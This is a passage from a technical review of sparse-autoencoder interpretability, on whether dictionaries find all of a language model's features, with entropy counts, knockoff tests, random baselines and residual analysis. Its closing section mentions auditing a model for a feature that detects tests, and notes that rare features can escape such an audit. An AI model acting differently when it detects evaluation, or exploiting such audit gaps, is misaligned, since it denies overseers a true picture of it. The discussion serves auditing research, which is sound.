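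They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones if the researcher sets the sparsity suitably. Features in small dictionaries should therefore also appear in larger ones. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%.

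Some split features even reappeared. The table shows how often the best latent for "begins with a" was active on inputs with each of three beginnings.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had merged the general feature with more specific ones. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest, the dip disappeared. Some reported splitting may therefore come from a sparsity setting that is too strict.

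This is the best evidence here that dictionaries can find stable features, but it doesn't show how many features there are in total. The proof of uniqueness requires an exact description of every text, and real SAEs' descriptions have some error. Peng and colleagues treat the true number as unknown and probably very large. Even the number of features their two models share depends on how strong a correlation counts as a match. The two largest dictionaries have about 11,000 matching features at a cutoff of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5.

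### Counting with entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the width with a number that takes account of how much each latent is used. They divide each latent's total activation by the sum over all latents, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The "effective" number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

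F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If 100 latents are used equally, F is 100. Unused width does not inflate F, because a latent that is never active adds nothing to it. But F doubles if every latent splits into two, each active on half of the original's inputs.

Whether F levels off therefore depends on whether the penalty prevents splitting. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three parity tasks, each to determine whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. They varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing throughout that range, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared.

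A count that levels off is better than one that grows without limit, but the level it reaches still depends on the set-up. Bereska and colleagues say that changing the SAE shifts all the counts, and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. In their main validation, across 100 toy models, the SAE-based count had a correlation of 0.94 with one calculated from the models' weights. This shows that the two counts rise and fall together, but not that either equals the number of features. For one layer of Pythia-70M, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in the text and about 10,000 in a caption, while 21,000 latents were active.

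The measure is also poorly suited to checking completeness because it gives rare features almost no weight. If a layer has 100 equally used features, adding one used a thousandth as much raises F by about 0.008, so an auditor looking for a rarely active feature would see almost no change in the count.

### Testing latents for false discoveries

Statisticians have a method for limiting the share of false positives among many candidates, called knockoffs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to latents in Pythia-70M and the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones:

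1. For each latent, generate a fake copy, or knockoff. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels beyond what the real latents already provide.
2. Train a classifier on the real and fake latents together.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from that of the original. For a latent with no real connection to the labels, the result W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
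4. Choose a cutoff t. The number of latents with W below −t then estimates how many with W above t are false positives.
5. Use the lowest t at which that estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the latents selected.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents on 4,096 sentences and selected 129 latents. The rule in step 5 implies that at most 11 latents had an equally strong negative score.

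The paper concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test can't show that the rejected latents are noise or spurious. A latent that perfectly detects French would be irrelevant to the sentiment of English reviews, so the method should reject it. The rejected group can also include relevant latents whose signal was too weak. The 10% limit holds only if the knockoffs imitate the latents accurately, and Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, although latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

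The more serious problem for a completeness claim is that a false discovery rate doesn't count the features a method missed. A method that reported three real features out of a million, and no false ones, would have a false discovery rate of zero.

### Random directions that score well

Without a list of true features, researchers usually judge latents by how well a short description predicts their activity, or by what happens when someone edits them. Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on learning the right directions. They left part of the SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest as usual.

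| Test | Fully trained | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of a fact and no others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions. The controls were only partly random, since training could still adjust the remaining parts, and some tests do distinguish them from trained dictionaries. With five latents per concept instead of one, the trained dictionaries led by 3% to 8%. In another test, by Makelov and colleagues, which required precise control of a known circuit in the model, a random dictionary did much worse than a trained one.

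People are also easily persuaded that a direction has a clear meaning. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. The annotators found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. This matters for any count of units with a clear description, including Cammarata's neurons. Tigges and colleagues do include random-direction baselines in their study.

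Tests with known answers are more demanding. On one kind of artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. In another study, which used different data and a different matching rule, recovery was nearly complete. For a model trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage of a list of board properties, while probes trained on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained most of the information that the dictionaries had failed to isolate.

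### What the dictionary leaves out

The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct. If it were pure noise, the dictionary might be complete. Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the activations with linear regression. Depending on the dictionary, they explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, averaged over coordinates, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Large dictionaries also made their biggest errors in much the same places as small ones.

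The residual therefore has structure, though some of it may come from features the SAE has already found. The penalty makes latents smaller than they should be, so a small part of each of these features remains in the residual. Engels and colleagues also suggest that activations contain a dense component, which a sparse dictionary is bound to miss.

A researcher could apply the noise tests for activations to the residual, comparing its spectrum with a baseline in which each neuron's sequence comes from a different text. An outlier would show that the neurons' errors still vary together. Finding no outliers would rule out only strong linear structure at that sample size. Weaker features could fall below the detection threshold, and many overlapping features could produce no gap.

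For example, suppose an SAE misses 10,000 independent, equally strong features in a layer of 768 neurons. Each is active on one token in 1,000, and their directions are spread evenly. The residual's true covariance is then a multiple of the identity matrix, just like that of white noise, but its fourth moments are different. Along an average direction, the excess kurtosis is about 0.3 instead of zero, and 77,000 independent tokens would measure it to within about 0.02. A test on the residual should therefore use more than eigenvalues. Positive excess kurtosis would still need careful interpretation, because residuals that are larger on some tokens than on others also raise it.

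A small residual can strongly affect a model's output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors that represent concepts in a language model into two parts. One part, built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part for a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder had that effect in only 5%. The experiment used a private model and nobody has repeated it yet, but it shows why accounting for 93% of the variance may not be enough to claim that all of a model's features have been found.

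Measuring how well the model predicts text with ĥ in place of h is more relevant than measuring variance, but it is still weak evidence of completeness. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a dictionary with half of the features, or even a tenth, might raise the model's prediction error only slightly. He estimated that inserting a single SAE of that time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

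### What a complete list would require

In their assessment of fifty open questions about superposition, Shi and colleagues class "How many features does a model have?" as reformulated, because it has no single answer until someone specifies which features to count. The number of features a layer could represent differs from the number a decoder can read out together and from the number the network can compute with. The width of a dictionary is a fourth quantity, which researchers choose when they train the dictionary.

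Anyone claiming to have found all of a model's features should first specify the layer, the inputs, the decoder, the acceptable error and the test for what counts as a feature. The method should then pass that test on trained networks of realistic size whose features are known. Shi and colleagues identify this as a major gap. Artificial data provide a full list of features but no trained network, and only some of the features are known for models that play board games.

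On the real model, the list of features should stay the same across seeds, widths and collections of text, and it should score well above random directions and an untrained network. These checks show that the listed features are real, but the claim also needs an estimate of how many are missing. To get one, a second team could list properties that the model demonstrably uses, including rare ones, without consulting the dictionary. The share of those properties that the dictionary contains would estimate its coverage of similar properties, though not of ones that neither team thought of.

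The last requirement is evidence that the list isn't missing any features. Failing to find more with one method is weak evidence, because another decoder might find some. Shi and colleagues note that showing a layer has no more readable features than dimensions would require an upper limit on their number that holds for every allowed decoder. A more practical test is to replace the residual with the residual from another text. If the model's behaviour changes, the list is missing something the model uses.

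### The case for a narrower count

Many uses of interpretability don't require a count of all the model's features. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to recognise people's professions, using data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. They needed to find only the latents that affected the classifier's decisions, and in Pythia-70M there were 67. A person examined these and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents changed nothing.

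A search for something specific may not need a dictionary. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression on the activations was better on average than probes built from latents, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind, much like Anthropic's, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems and measuring progress on them.

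A count can also be relative to an error tolerance. A researcher might report that 5,000 latents are enough to keep the model's answers within a stated distance of the originals on 99.9% of a given set of texts. Others can check that claim, and it remains meaningful even if a different dictionary needs only 4,000. Gavish and Donoho's threshold similarly kept two of the five features because two gave the best reconstruction.

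The narrower count is enough when the task and the inputs are known in advance. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no feature for detecting tests needs more, because such a feature might respond only to inputs outside the chosen set. Suppose the auditor replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions on 30,000 independent texts, and the model's behaviour never changes. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the replacement would change the behaviour on fewer than one in 10,000 texts of that kind. But a feature that responds to one text in a million would probably not have been active on any of the 30,000.
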